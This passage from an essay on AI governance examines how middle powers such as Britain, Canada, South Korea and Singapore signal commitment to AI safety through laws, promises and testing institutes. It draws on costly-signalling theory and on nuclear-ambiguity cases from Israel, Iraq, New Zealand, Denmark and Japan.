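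The loss of 8 is the most disputable figure, because it includes only harm that this government's rule would prevent. If foreign developers ignored the rule, it would prevent almost no harm, and waiting would again be the better choice. A government may also count only the harm to its own citizens. If they would suffer a quarter of the loss, waiting appears to be worth 6 − 2 = 4, even though it is worth −2 when everyone's losses are counted. A government can therefore hedge rationally in its own interest and still leave the world less safe.

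### How much hedging explains

Most of Tran's Korean evidence is about trade. The waivers protected Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories, but they didn't require anyone to test an AI model or give South Korea a say in how American companies test theirs. Her main Korean example on AI safety is the Basic Act, an explicit law. In Tran's defense, chips and safety may be getting harder to separate, since a government that depends on Washington for chips and frontier models may hesitate to regulate American developers. The export control on Mythos 5 has strengthened this argument since Tran wrote. But while this is evidence that South Korea has reason to be careful, it is little evidence that being careful has given the country influence over safety.

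Her design also can't show that hedging caused the outcomes she describes. She chose three states she considered influential and looked for mechanisms that fit them. She didn't compare them with similar states that hedged and gained nothing, or with states that gained influence after choosing a side. Britain, for example, is a close American ally and still brought China to Bletchley.

Tran acknowledges most of these limits. She presents the paper as an initial exploration, calls for more cases, and does not claim a full causal theory. Studies like hers can still identify a mechanism worth testing. But she also writes that the outcomes need not reflect conscious intent, which is hard to reconcile with her description of ambiguity as optimization. If South Korea's delays came from indecision or pressure from industry, other governments could learn little from them about whether to delay on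 purpose.

Singapore's influence may come more from precise technical work than from keeping its position open. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of safety research rivals could share without leaking secrets, advancing dangerous capabilities or giving each other a chance to do harm. It finds that methods for verifying claims about AI systems and shared technical protocols look relatively suitable, but that tests of whether a model could help build weapons may expose information governments want to keep secret. Singapore's work on testing methods and standards is close to the areas the paper recommends, so the subject may have attracted both sides as much as the host did.

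The best argument for Singapore's openness to both sides is that technical work needs experts to meet in person. American and Chinese experts may find it easier to attend a meeting in Singapore than in Washington or Beijing, and Singapore's good relations with both governments probably make its invitations easier to accept. But a neutral host isn't essential, since Chinese and Western scientists have also agreed joint statements on AI safety at meetings in Britain and Italy, both members of NATO. Once the experts met in Singapore, the precision of the work gave them something they could agree on.

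## Promising binding law: the United Kingdom and Canada

South Korea passed a law on advanced AI and then mostly held back from enforcing it. Britain and Canada each promised a law but have not passed one. Their records help show what an explicit promise is worth when a government doesn't keep it, and whether partners can judge its intentions in some other way.

### Why a costly promise can persuade

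Any government can announce that it takes AI safety seriously, so the announcement is weak evidence that it does. The political scientist James Fearon studied the same problem in military crises. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he asked how leaders can convince other states of intentions that outsiders can't observe. They have to do something they would be unwilling to do if they were insincere, and Fearon distinguished two ways of doing this.

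Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise that would be painful to abandon. They suffer only if they back down, because, in Fearon's account, their own public then punishes them. Leaders sink costs when they spend money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever they do next.

An invented example shows why the penalty for breaking a promise matters. Suppose a government gains 5 in trust from its partners by promising to pass a law on frontier AI. If it keeps the promise, a sincere government would lose 3, because it wants much of what the law would do, while an insincere one would lose 7. A government that promises nothing gets 0.

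| Cost of breaking the promise | Sincere government | Insincere government | What partners learn from the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promises and breaks it: 5 − 1 = 4 | Promises and breaks it: 5 − 1 = 4 | Nothing |
| 4 | Promises and keeps it: 5 − 3 = 2 | Promises and breaks it: 5 − 4 = 1 | Nothing until one government breaks it |
| 6 | Promises and keeps it: 5 − 3 = 2 | Stays silent: 0 | Whoever promises is sincere |

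If the penalty for breaking the promise is 1, both governments promise, and even the sincere one is better off breaking its promise. If the penalty is 6, the insincere government would lose 2 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it, so it makes no promise. The penalty has to be larger than the trust gained, here 5, to keep insincere governments from promising. The example holds that trust constant, but partners who notice that everyone makes the same promise would presumably trust it less, which hurts sincere governments too.

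Sinking costs works without a penalty. Suppose the government instead spends 8 on an institute that tests AI models. If it cares about safety, it gets 5 in value from the institute's work, so its net cost is 3. If it doesn't, it gets only 1, so its net cost is 7. If the institute earns either kind of government 5 in trust, the one that cares ends up 2 ahead and the other 2 behind, so only the one that cares will build it.

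In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders don't always behave this way. The distinction also applies outside military crises. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, used it to separate two ways such institutions might influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals.

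### Do voters punish broken promises?

A public commitment ties a leader's hands only if somebody punishes the leader for backing down. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for this punishment in international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent. In these crises, no public that opposed a tough policy punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

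Leaders also seldom made specific threats that voters could hold them to. They were much more likely to warn of unspecified "grave consequences" than to name a military response. They also left themselves loopholes, so a leader who wanted to retreat could argue that the opponent had not done quite what the threat covered.

These findings don't apply straightforwardly to AI, because voters may forgive a leader who avoids a war more easily than one who fails to pass a law they wanted. In the few crises where Snyder and Borghard found that empty threats hurt leaders politically, the public had favoured the tough policy from the start. British opinion on AI seems similar. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator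 with enforcement powers.

But people can support a regulator without changing their vote over it, and those who feel strongly would blame a government for failing to regulate whether or not it had promised to. So the domestic penalty for breaking a promise on AI is probably, in the example's terms, closer to 1 than to 6.

### Britain's pledge

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won the election, it made a weaker promise in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws. The speech said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but gave no date.

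*From Turing to Tomorrow* noted that no bill had appeared a year later. In October 2025 a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the government had reportedly delayed its consultation until the new year. The witness expected a narrow bill because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In November a minister could not confirm when any bill would come, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In December the technology minister told lawmakers that she did not expect a general AI bill in the next session of Parliament, according to Hersey's *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (2025).

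The King's Speech of May 2026 left out the government's pledge on the most powerful AI models. In the June debate, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped it. Lord Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave AI more prominence. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became minister for AI with a seat at Cabinet meetings, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In that report, published in September, the committee of MPs and peers called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It wanted the law to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and put responsibility on the companies best able to prevent harm.

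The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view of the gaps two months later. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten, including that officials have no legal right to examine a model and no power to stop one.

On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government had set no timetable for a bill.

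The government has not technically broken its promise, because this Parliament can last until 2029. Unlike the companies at Seoul, British ministers had no deadline, so they could let more than two years pass without clearly breaking their promise.

### The AI Security Institute as a signal

The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and has funded the institute under two governing parties and three prime ministers. The minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the renamed AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by June 2026, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found.

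If she is right, the institute has changed developers' conduct, which is hard to say of any summit declaration. Her statement warrants some caution because she spoke for the department that runs the institute and did not describe the changes.

The institute gained wider attention through its testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, which showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. According to Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the preview model for safety testing. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, as saying that many other countries were now "extremely interested in working with us". She named France, Germany and Canada as partners with which Britain could help shape a technology that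 the United States and China dominate.

Kendall also insisted that this work would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. She had good reason to, because the institute depends on American companies for the models it tests. The companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory power (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

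Peers drew opposite lessons from this. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, thought Anthropic's decision to submit Mythos showed that companies already have commercial reasons to put safety first. Lord Watson had warned earlier in the debate that a company driven more blindly by profit might not make the same choice. One company's cooperation is weak evidence that others will cooperate, and a voluntary arrangement is likely to fail first with the developers that most need testing.

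#### What the spending proves

The institute is less clear than the signal in the invented example. Its findings go to the Home Office and to Britain's cybersecurity agency, so a government that cared only about its own defences might also have built it. Britain's spending is therefore good evidence that it takes dangerous models seriously, but much weaker evidence that it would accept limits on its own industry to protect people elsewhere.

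Britain also has not sunk the whole cost of the institute, because it has to keep paying for staff and computing power and can stop. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds "installment costs" to Fearon's two mechanisms, and this seems a better description of an institute with a running budget. In Quek's experiments, all the mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high. A testing institute costs very little relative to a national budget, which may limit how much other governments read into it.

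Lord Tarassenko also saw that a future government with different views could repurpose the institute or close it overnight, because it is only a unit within a ministry. He proposed a bill to make it an independent body in law, which he said would signal to other countries that Britain's commitment was permanent. In Fearon's terms, the bill would use a sunk cost to tie the government's hands, since ministers would need a vote in Parliament to abolish the institute. The bill did not win a place in the ballot for parliamentary time.

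The institute does have influence within the British government. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The next day he read from the letter to MPs, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

### Britain's reasons for waiting

Ministers have defended the delay in several ways, and some of their arguments are much better than others.

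Baroness Lloyd argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, so most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The government had written to 19 regulators in January 2026 to ask for their plans. She also pointed out that data protection and online safety laws already apply to AI.

This is a reasonable case against one law for every use of AI, which was the subject of the debate, but it doesn't explain why the government dropped a much narrower promise about a few developers. No sector regulator supervises the training of a frontier model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks.

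Narayan went further in autumn 2026, telling an event at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

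John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material without permission, the owners can sue, but the copying is rarely a crime. The closest British test case, between the picture agency Getty Images and the developer Stability AI, did not settle the point, because Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

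Even if Narayan were right about the law, his argument would not address most of the danger. Copyright rules have nothing to do with whether a model can help build a weapon, and people in Britain use models trained in the United States.

#### International principles first

Burnham's argument is stronger. A developer that faces different rules in every country may delay its products in the strictest one or move work elsewhere. Shared principles would give governments a common basis for their laws. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also stresses how little leverage Britain has alone. Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

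Waiting may help Britain as a negotiator too. Snyder and Borghard explain that leaders often keep their threats ambiguous so they can learn what the other side will accept before they commit. A government that had just passed a detailed law might find it hard to accept a different rule proposed by its partners, even a good one.

But the governments with most to lose from common rules can then decide how long Britain waits. Burnham is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, more than three years after the original pledge. At the United Nations in September 2026, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" on global AI standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If Washington refuses, Britain will have little time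 left in this Parliament to pass its own law.

Burnham accepted that the pace of development might require safeguards before the summit. That leaves room for an earlier bill, but he did not say what would trigger one.

A British law would also give partners stronger evidence of commitment than most middle powers' laws would, because Britain would suffer some of the harm if Google DeepMind moved staff out of London to avoid it.

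### Canada's lost law

Canada got further than Britain because it published a bill. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The Act would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems but left much of the detail, including which systems counted as high-impact, to later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models as well.

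In September 2023, while Parliament was considering the bill, the Canadian government issued a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. The code included measures on risk assessment, testing and human oversight, and was explicitly a stopgap until the law took effect.

The law never passed. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended, which killed all unfinished government bills. The code remained, but no binding rules followed. Cohere, Canada's leading developer, had signed the code but came last in Stelling and colleagues' grading of safety frameworks.

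The bill died along with everything else before Parliament, so its failure is poor evidence that Canada was insincere. The next government's actions are more informative. Mark Carney took office in March 2025 and appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said in June that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits. Solomon's defence, which resembled Burnham's, was that neither the United States nor China wanted constraints, so it would be hard for Canada to impose them alone. No replacement for the Act appears to have become law by December 2026.

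Canada has also put money into AI safety, opening a safety institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Its programme to expand the country's computing power is worth £1.1 billion, according to *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. That is about forty times the institute's budget, so Canada's spending mainly signals an interest in building and using AI.

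#### Carney and a coalition of middle powers

At Davos in January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to work together. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the great powers and the giant cloud companies). His main concern here was dependence, and a country can reduce its dependence on American AI without making any model safer. The RUSI commentary, which quotes the speech, mostly proposes ways for Canada and Britain to use AI in their economies and armed forces. It also recommends that Canada's institute share testing work with Britain's, and cites a small joint project on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend.

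That June, policy advisers and advocates discussed a safety coalition at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported the discussion under a rule that protects speakers' identities. One adviser complained that there had been little meaningful follow-up to Carney's speech. If Carney called for a pause in AI development, the adviser said, "nothing would happen", because Canada did not yet have enough to bargain with. The adviser thought this made a coalition necessary.

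Another participant had recently visited California and reported that many people working on frontier models wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate", because they did not consider the American government a reliable partner. This account is second-hand, and employees who worry about safety may have little say over what their companies do. Still, it suggests a coalition might find some support inside the industry.

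Carney seemed less committed to acting without Washington. At the G7 summit the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Canada had previously organised a landmine treaty without the great powers, but Carney may have judged that an AI coalition would achieve little without the country where most of the developers are.

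According to *Burnham*, a Norwegian news report in Teknisk Ukeblad, Canada joined more than 20 countries in September 2026 in backing an appeal by Finland and Norway for human control of AI. At the end of 2026, Canada's approach combines a voluntary code, a small institute and international cooperation, but imposes no binding duties on frontier developers.

### What the missing laws cost

Britain seems to have found it easier to get cooperation as its bill became less likely, even though broken promises might be expected to damage credibility. The institute tested Mythos four months after the technology minister ruled out a bill for the coming session, and other governments asked to learn from it. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about his international plans in the days before he announced them. Developers evidently didn't make their cooperation conditional on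 a British law.

Companies may even have cooperated more readily because Britain had no binding law, since they lose little by showing their models to officials who can't block them. Or they may have cooperated partly to make a law seem unnecessary, in which case the threat of legislation was useful and Britain has been giving it up. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. If companies become less forthcoming now that ministers have put off a bill indefinitely, the second will look more likely.

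The clearest criticism has come from a British peer, who complained in January 2026 that the country lagged behind the EU, South Korea and Singapore (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Singapore is an odd comparison because its guidance, like Britain's, is voluntary.

Britain's position could be more awkward in negotiations. It refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text lacked clarity on governance, but it has since been unclear about its own law. By 22 September 2026 it had also not signed the Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before a model's release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). A government that doubts Burnham's plan can reasonably ask why Britain wants others to accept rules it has not adopted itself.

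Canada signed that declaration, but signing required no new Canadian law and affected few Canadian companies, so it is weak evidence of what Canada would do if safety became expensive. The Ottawa adviser complained mainly about a lack of power. Reviving the Act would not have solved that, although it would have given Canada something to show potential partners.

Both governments could make their intentions more believable without waiting for the United States. Britain could publish a draft bill with a date for its introduction, or establish its institute in law before the 2027 summit. Canada could reintroduce the general-purpose provisions of its failed Act as a short, separate bill. Each step would leave most details open to negotiation but give critics a specific promise to hold ministers to.

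## Ambiguity in nuclear weapons policy

The clearest cases of deliberate ambiguity in foreign policy involve nuclear weapons. Some governments refuse to reveal whether they have the bomb, and others refuse to reveal when they would use it. Several allies of the United States have been vague about whether they would tolerate nuclear weapons in their own ports. Their situation is closer to that of a middle power dealing with American AI companies.

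### When doubt can replace weapons

The conventional view is that doubt about a country's weapons makes war more likely and inspections make it less likely. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, used game theory to show that this can be wrong. In their model, a big power decides whether to attack a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons:

1. Each leader privately knows something. The big power's leader knows how much an attack would be worth, and the small power's leader knows whether he is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy leader isn't irrational, but he might share weapons with terrorists.
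2. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. The big power sees neither the decision nor the result.
3. The small power decides whether to admit inspectors. They never make mistakes about weapons, but they can't tell what kind of leader owns them.
4. The big power attacks or holds back.

An attack always hurts the small power, but weapons reduce its loss and also hurt the attacker. If there is no attack, the small power's weapons still do the big power some harm, and much more if the small power is crazy.

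The big power's leader may be a dove, who would rather leave an unarmed country alone, or a hawk, who attacks whether or not the country is armed. Opportunists fall in between and attack a country they know to be unarmed, but leave an armed one alone if its leader is probably normal.

Opportunists give the small power a reason to arm. They attack if inspectors find no weapons, so full disclosure makes weapons very valuable. If they don't know whether the small power is armed, some hold back, and it gets part of the protection of weapons without having them. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt".

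An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 40% of the big power's possible leaders are doves, 50% are opportunists and 10% are hawks. An attack reduces the small power's payoff by 10 if it is unarmed and by 6 if it is armed. Acquiring a weapon reduces its payoff by 1.2, allowing for failed attempts.

| | Expected loss if unarmed | Expected loss if armed | Value of the weapon |
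|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows whether it is armed | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Nobody knows, and the chance of attack is 30% | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 1.2 |

With full disclosure, the weapon is worth much more than it costs, so the small power always tries to get one. Ambiguity reduces the weapon's value to exactly its cost, so the small power may or may not try. The model tends towards this balance because, if normal leaders never armed, the big power would worry less and attack more often, which would make weapons worth buying again. Doubt can therefore replace some weapons but not all of them, since it disappears unless some small powers arm.

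The model also explains why an armed country might hide its weapons. If it revealed them, the big power might conclude that the country's leader was crazy and attack for that reason.

Whether the big power benefits from this ambiguity depends on the cost of weapons. If they are very expensive, the small power won't build them even with inspections, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it has. At costs in between, every type of big-power leader prefers ambiguity because it makes arming less likely.

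The small power may still be worse off, because some opportunists will attack an armed country they would have left alone if they had known about its weapons. Conciliatory messages from the big power don't necessarily help, because hawks and doves both want to discourage the small power from arming and will both send them. If hawks are common enough, the messages won't reassure the small power.

### Israel and Iraq

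Most observers believe Israel has nuclear weapons, but its government has never confirmed this. A Columbia University seminar blog, *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), called Israel a particularly puzzling case because an open threat would seem a better deterrent. One explanation, cited by Baliga and Sjöström, is that ambiguity lets Israel deter its enemies without an announcement that might bring sanctions or start a regional arms race.

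Their model only partly fits Israel. It helps explain why an armed state would keep quiet, but its main result, that doubt can reduce the need for weapons, doesn't apply to a country that seems to have built them. There also isn't much doubt left about whether Israel has them. Israel mainly withholds official confirmation, which probably makes it easier for friendly governments not to respond.

Iraq before 2003 looks like a better match. It had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade. Baliga and Sjöström cite research in which Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought certainty would encourage his enemies to attack.

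In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) draw on work by Gregory Koblentz to argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared for his own safety. They reject the common account that Iraq kept up doubt about its weapons to deter Iran. The United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had no weapons, inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected him.

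Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger to the regime. This evidence favours Coe and Vaynman's explanation, since a government that only wanted to create doubt would have had less reason to concentrate its obstruction on places that mattered to its leader's survival. But Saddam could have had both motives.

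Whatever Saddam Hussein's motive, the doubt about Iraq's weapons didn't protect him. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had previously hidden its programmes so well that the lack of evidence didn't surprise them. The United States invaded the next year. Baliga and Sjöström briefly describe a type of leader who would leave an unarmed country alone but attack one that might be both armed and crazy, in which case ambiguity can provoke the attack it is meant to deter.

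A later paper, *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a country with two possible enemies, one tempted to attack if the country is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. If Saddam did have Iran in mind as well as the United States, he faced roughly this problem, and no single level of doubt about his weapons was likely to keep both from attacking.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

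Saddam's fear of inspectors is an extreme case of a more general problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is so expensive, because inspections reveal too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of cheating alone can't explain why agreements are so rare, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

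Monitoring under an arms agreement therefore has to be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose a state will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 70%, but inspections that achieve more than 50% would expose too many of its secrets. No level of inspection would then work, even if both sides would be better off with a deal.

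One of the two main ways out is available when one side can monitor the other without its help. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their aircraft or armies. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, but a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to military ones. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, and Britain, whose First Lord of the Admiralty worried about the "bareness of the cupboard", feared that these would expose how weak its defences were.

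States can also design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Later talks produced a treaty with narrower inspections. American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

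Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in all the arms races they chose to study, which account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This is good evidence that the problem is common, but it is harder to show that it was decisive each time. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object to arms agreements mainly because the trade-off rules out inspections strong enough to satisfy them.

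Both models depend on the inspecting side being unable to promise credibly that it won't use what it learns. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the small power's dangerous secret is that it has no weapons, which even a perfectly designed inspection would reveal. Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic because the danger in their model comes from other secrets, which a better inspection might not reveal.

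### The commitment trap

A government can also be vague about how it would use weapons that everyone knows it has. In 1996 the American defence secretary, William Perry, told the Senate that the United States chose "not to specify in detail" how it would respond to a chemical attack, but that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming". The aim was to make enemies think nuclear retaliation was possible without promising it.

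In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, Sagan (2000) argued that even vague hints can trap the government that makes them. An attacker considers how much harm retaliation would do and how likely it is. That likelihood depends partly on the interests at stake, the risk of counter-retaliation, the legitimacy of the response and the leader's general reputation. A hint shouldn't change the attacker's view of any of these, because a bluffing leader could make the same hint. It can only make inaction more damaging to the leader's reputation. A threat therefore deters only to the extent that it makes the leader more likely to carry it out.

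In an invented example, a hint of nuclear retaliation lowers the chance of a chemical attack from 10% to 6%, but raises the chance of a nuclear response to such an attack from 5% to 50%. The overall chance of nuclear use rises sixfold, from 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) to 3% (0.06 × 0.50).

Sagan's main historical evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, but did not specify what he would do. When American officials discovered the missiles in October, Kennedy felt bound by his warning and told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care."

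This seems to conflict with Snyder and Borghard's finding that voters hardly ever punish leaders for empty threats. But a leader who expects to be punished may act on that belief even if it is wrong, and Sagan notes that scholars who disagree about how much reputation matters still agree that leaders take it seriously. The vague wording probably did help Kennedy in one respect, by letting him choose a naval blockade over an air strike without contradicting himself.

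The 1991 Gulf War is often cited as a success for vague threats, because Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons. President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation but left the matter open in public. In a letter to Saddam Hussein, he warned of "the strongest possible response" to chemical or biological attacks, terrorism or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq then sponsored terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields. Iraqi officials later claimed that fear of nuclear weapons had stopped them from using chemical ones, but Sagan points out that this claim made them look like victims. Bush's secretary of state had also threatened to remove the Iraqi regime, which may have worried Saddam more.

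Bush and his colleagues revealed in their memoirs that they had been bluffing. Sagan thought this would push future presidents to make more explicit threats, since an enemy might assume another vague threat was also a bluff. He recommended a clear commitment to devastating conventional retaliation instead. More than two decades later, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Sagan was still urging the United States to replace calculated ambiguity.

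### Allies that asked and allies that did not

For decades the United States refused to confirm or deny that any particular warship carried nuclear weapons. Kristensen writes in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant* that the policy emerged in the 1950s in response to protests in European ports. Officials later justified it by saying that it protected against terrorists and complicated Soviet planning, but Kristensen argues that its central aim was always to keep foreign ports open.

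The US policy of neither confirming nor denying that its ships carried nuclear weapons worked only if the host country stayed vague too. If a government that banned nuclear weapons announced that it had checked a ship and was satisfied it carried none, it would reveal what the United States wanted to hide. New Zealand, Denmark and Japan all had such bans but handled ship visits differently.

#### New Zealand

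David Lange's Labour government won power in July 1984 after promising to make New Zealand nuclear-free. Many New Zealanders supported this but also wanted to keep ANZUS, their alliance with Australia and the United States. The US government then proposed a visit by the USS *Buchanan*, an ageing destroyer that could fire nuclear anti-submarine rockets but was unlikely to be carrying any.

Lange had hoped for a ship whose nuclear status was less ambiguous. "Near-uncertainty was not now enough for us," he recalled, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. His government refused the Buchanan's visit on 4 February 1985. Within days the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand, and the secretary of state, George Shultz, confirmed that the American security guarantee had ended.

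Shultz seems to have understood why the usual arrangement failed. Geoffrey Palmer, the deputy prime minister, wrote in a memoir that Shultz told him New Zealanders would not accept the "ambivalences" because they came from a small, law-abiding country with a very direct form of democracy (quoted in Slightly Intrepid, *Neither confirm nor deny*, 2015).

In 1987 New Zealand's Parliament wrote the country's ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships into law. The New Zealand government had to judge whether a ship was nuclear-armed, and the policy did not require Washington to confirm or deny it. Kristensen notes that this point is commonly misunderstood.

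New Zealand suffered limited consequences. The United States classified it as "a friend, not an ally", and New Zealand's forces lost regular training with the United States. But Te Ara's *United States and New Zealand* records that the American share of New Zealand's imports and exports was higher in 1990 than in 1984. In 2012 the American defence secretary visited and eased restrictions on New Zealand's navy, although the ban remained in place.

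#### Denmark

Denmark also banned nuclear weapons from its territory in peacetime, but did not ask whether visiting ships carried them. In July 1986 its ambassador to New Zealand explained that Denmark did not want "an expression of distrust to hang in the air between allies". Press Association's *N.Z., Danish nuclear policies differ* reported that 11 American warships had visited Danish ports in 1985. One of them, the USS *Ticonderoga*, carried the same type of rocket system as the *Buchanan*.

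In April 1988 the Danish parliament voted to remind the captain of every visiting warship of Denmark's ban on nuclear weapons. The resolution didn't require anyone to reveal a ship's weapons, but the government treated it as a threat to NATO and called an election. The government also invited US Secretary of State George Shultz to express concern publicly, according to the Nuclear Information Project's *The 1988 National Election*. After the election, Denmark sent embassies a note that restated the ban but respected the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons on ships. Washington replied without mentioning the ban, and a month later sent another destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons.

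By then Denmark had tolerated much more in Greenland. In November 1957 the American ambassador asked whether Denmark wanted to be told before the United States stored nuclear weapons there. Prime Minister H. C. Hansen answered in a note he called "informal, personal, highly secret", according to the Office of the Historian's *Informal Record of Remarks*. He did not object, and Washington took this as permission. The Nautilus Institute's *Denmark FOIA Documents* records that the United States kept nuclear weapons at Thule Air Base at times between 1958 and 1965.

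The secret began to come out after an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in January 1968, as Christensen (2009) recounts in a report for the Danish foreign minister. Even in 1995, when a government inquiry exposed Hansen's reply, the foreign minister at the time insisted that there had been no nuclear weapons on the ground. A few days later the United States told him that there had been, according to the Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate*.

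#### Japan

Japan announced in 1967 that it would not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. The United States was also supposed to consult Japan before bringing any in. Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* (2010) reported that a foreign ministry panel had found "a tacit agreement" since 1960 to let nuclear-armed ships into port without consultation. Previous governments had denied this for decades.

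Japanese officials had feared that if they insisted on being consulted, all American ships might stay away, which would endanger the alliance, according to Heritage Foundation's *Politics of Well-Known Japanese “Secrets” Risk American Nuclear Umbrella*. New Zealand's experience later suggested that the fear was justified. But The Japan Times' *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'* reported that the panel concluded the governments had been "dishonest", and that the foreign minister couldn't rule out that nuclear weapons had entered the country.

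#### Comparing the three

| | New Zealand | Denmark | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to American ships | Made its own judgement and refused | Restated the ban but didn't ask | Tacitly allowed them in |
| Main gain | A ban it could enforce | Full membership of NATO | Continued American protection |
| Main loss | Security guarantee, military training and intelligence | Control over its own ban, and later public trust | Control over its own ban, and later public trust |

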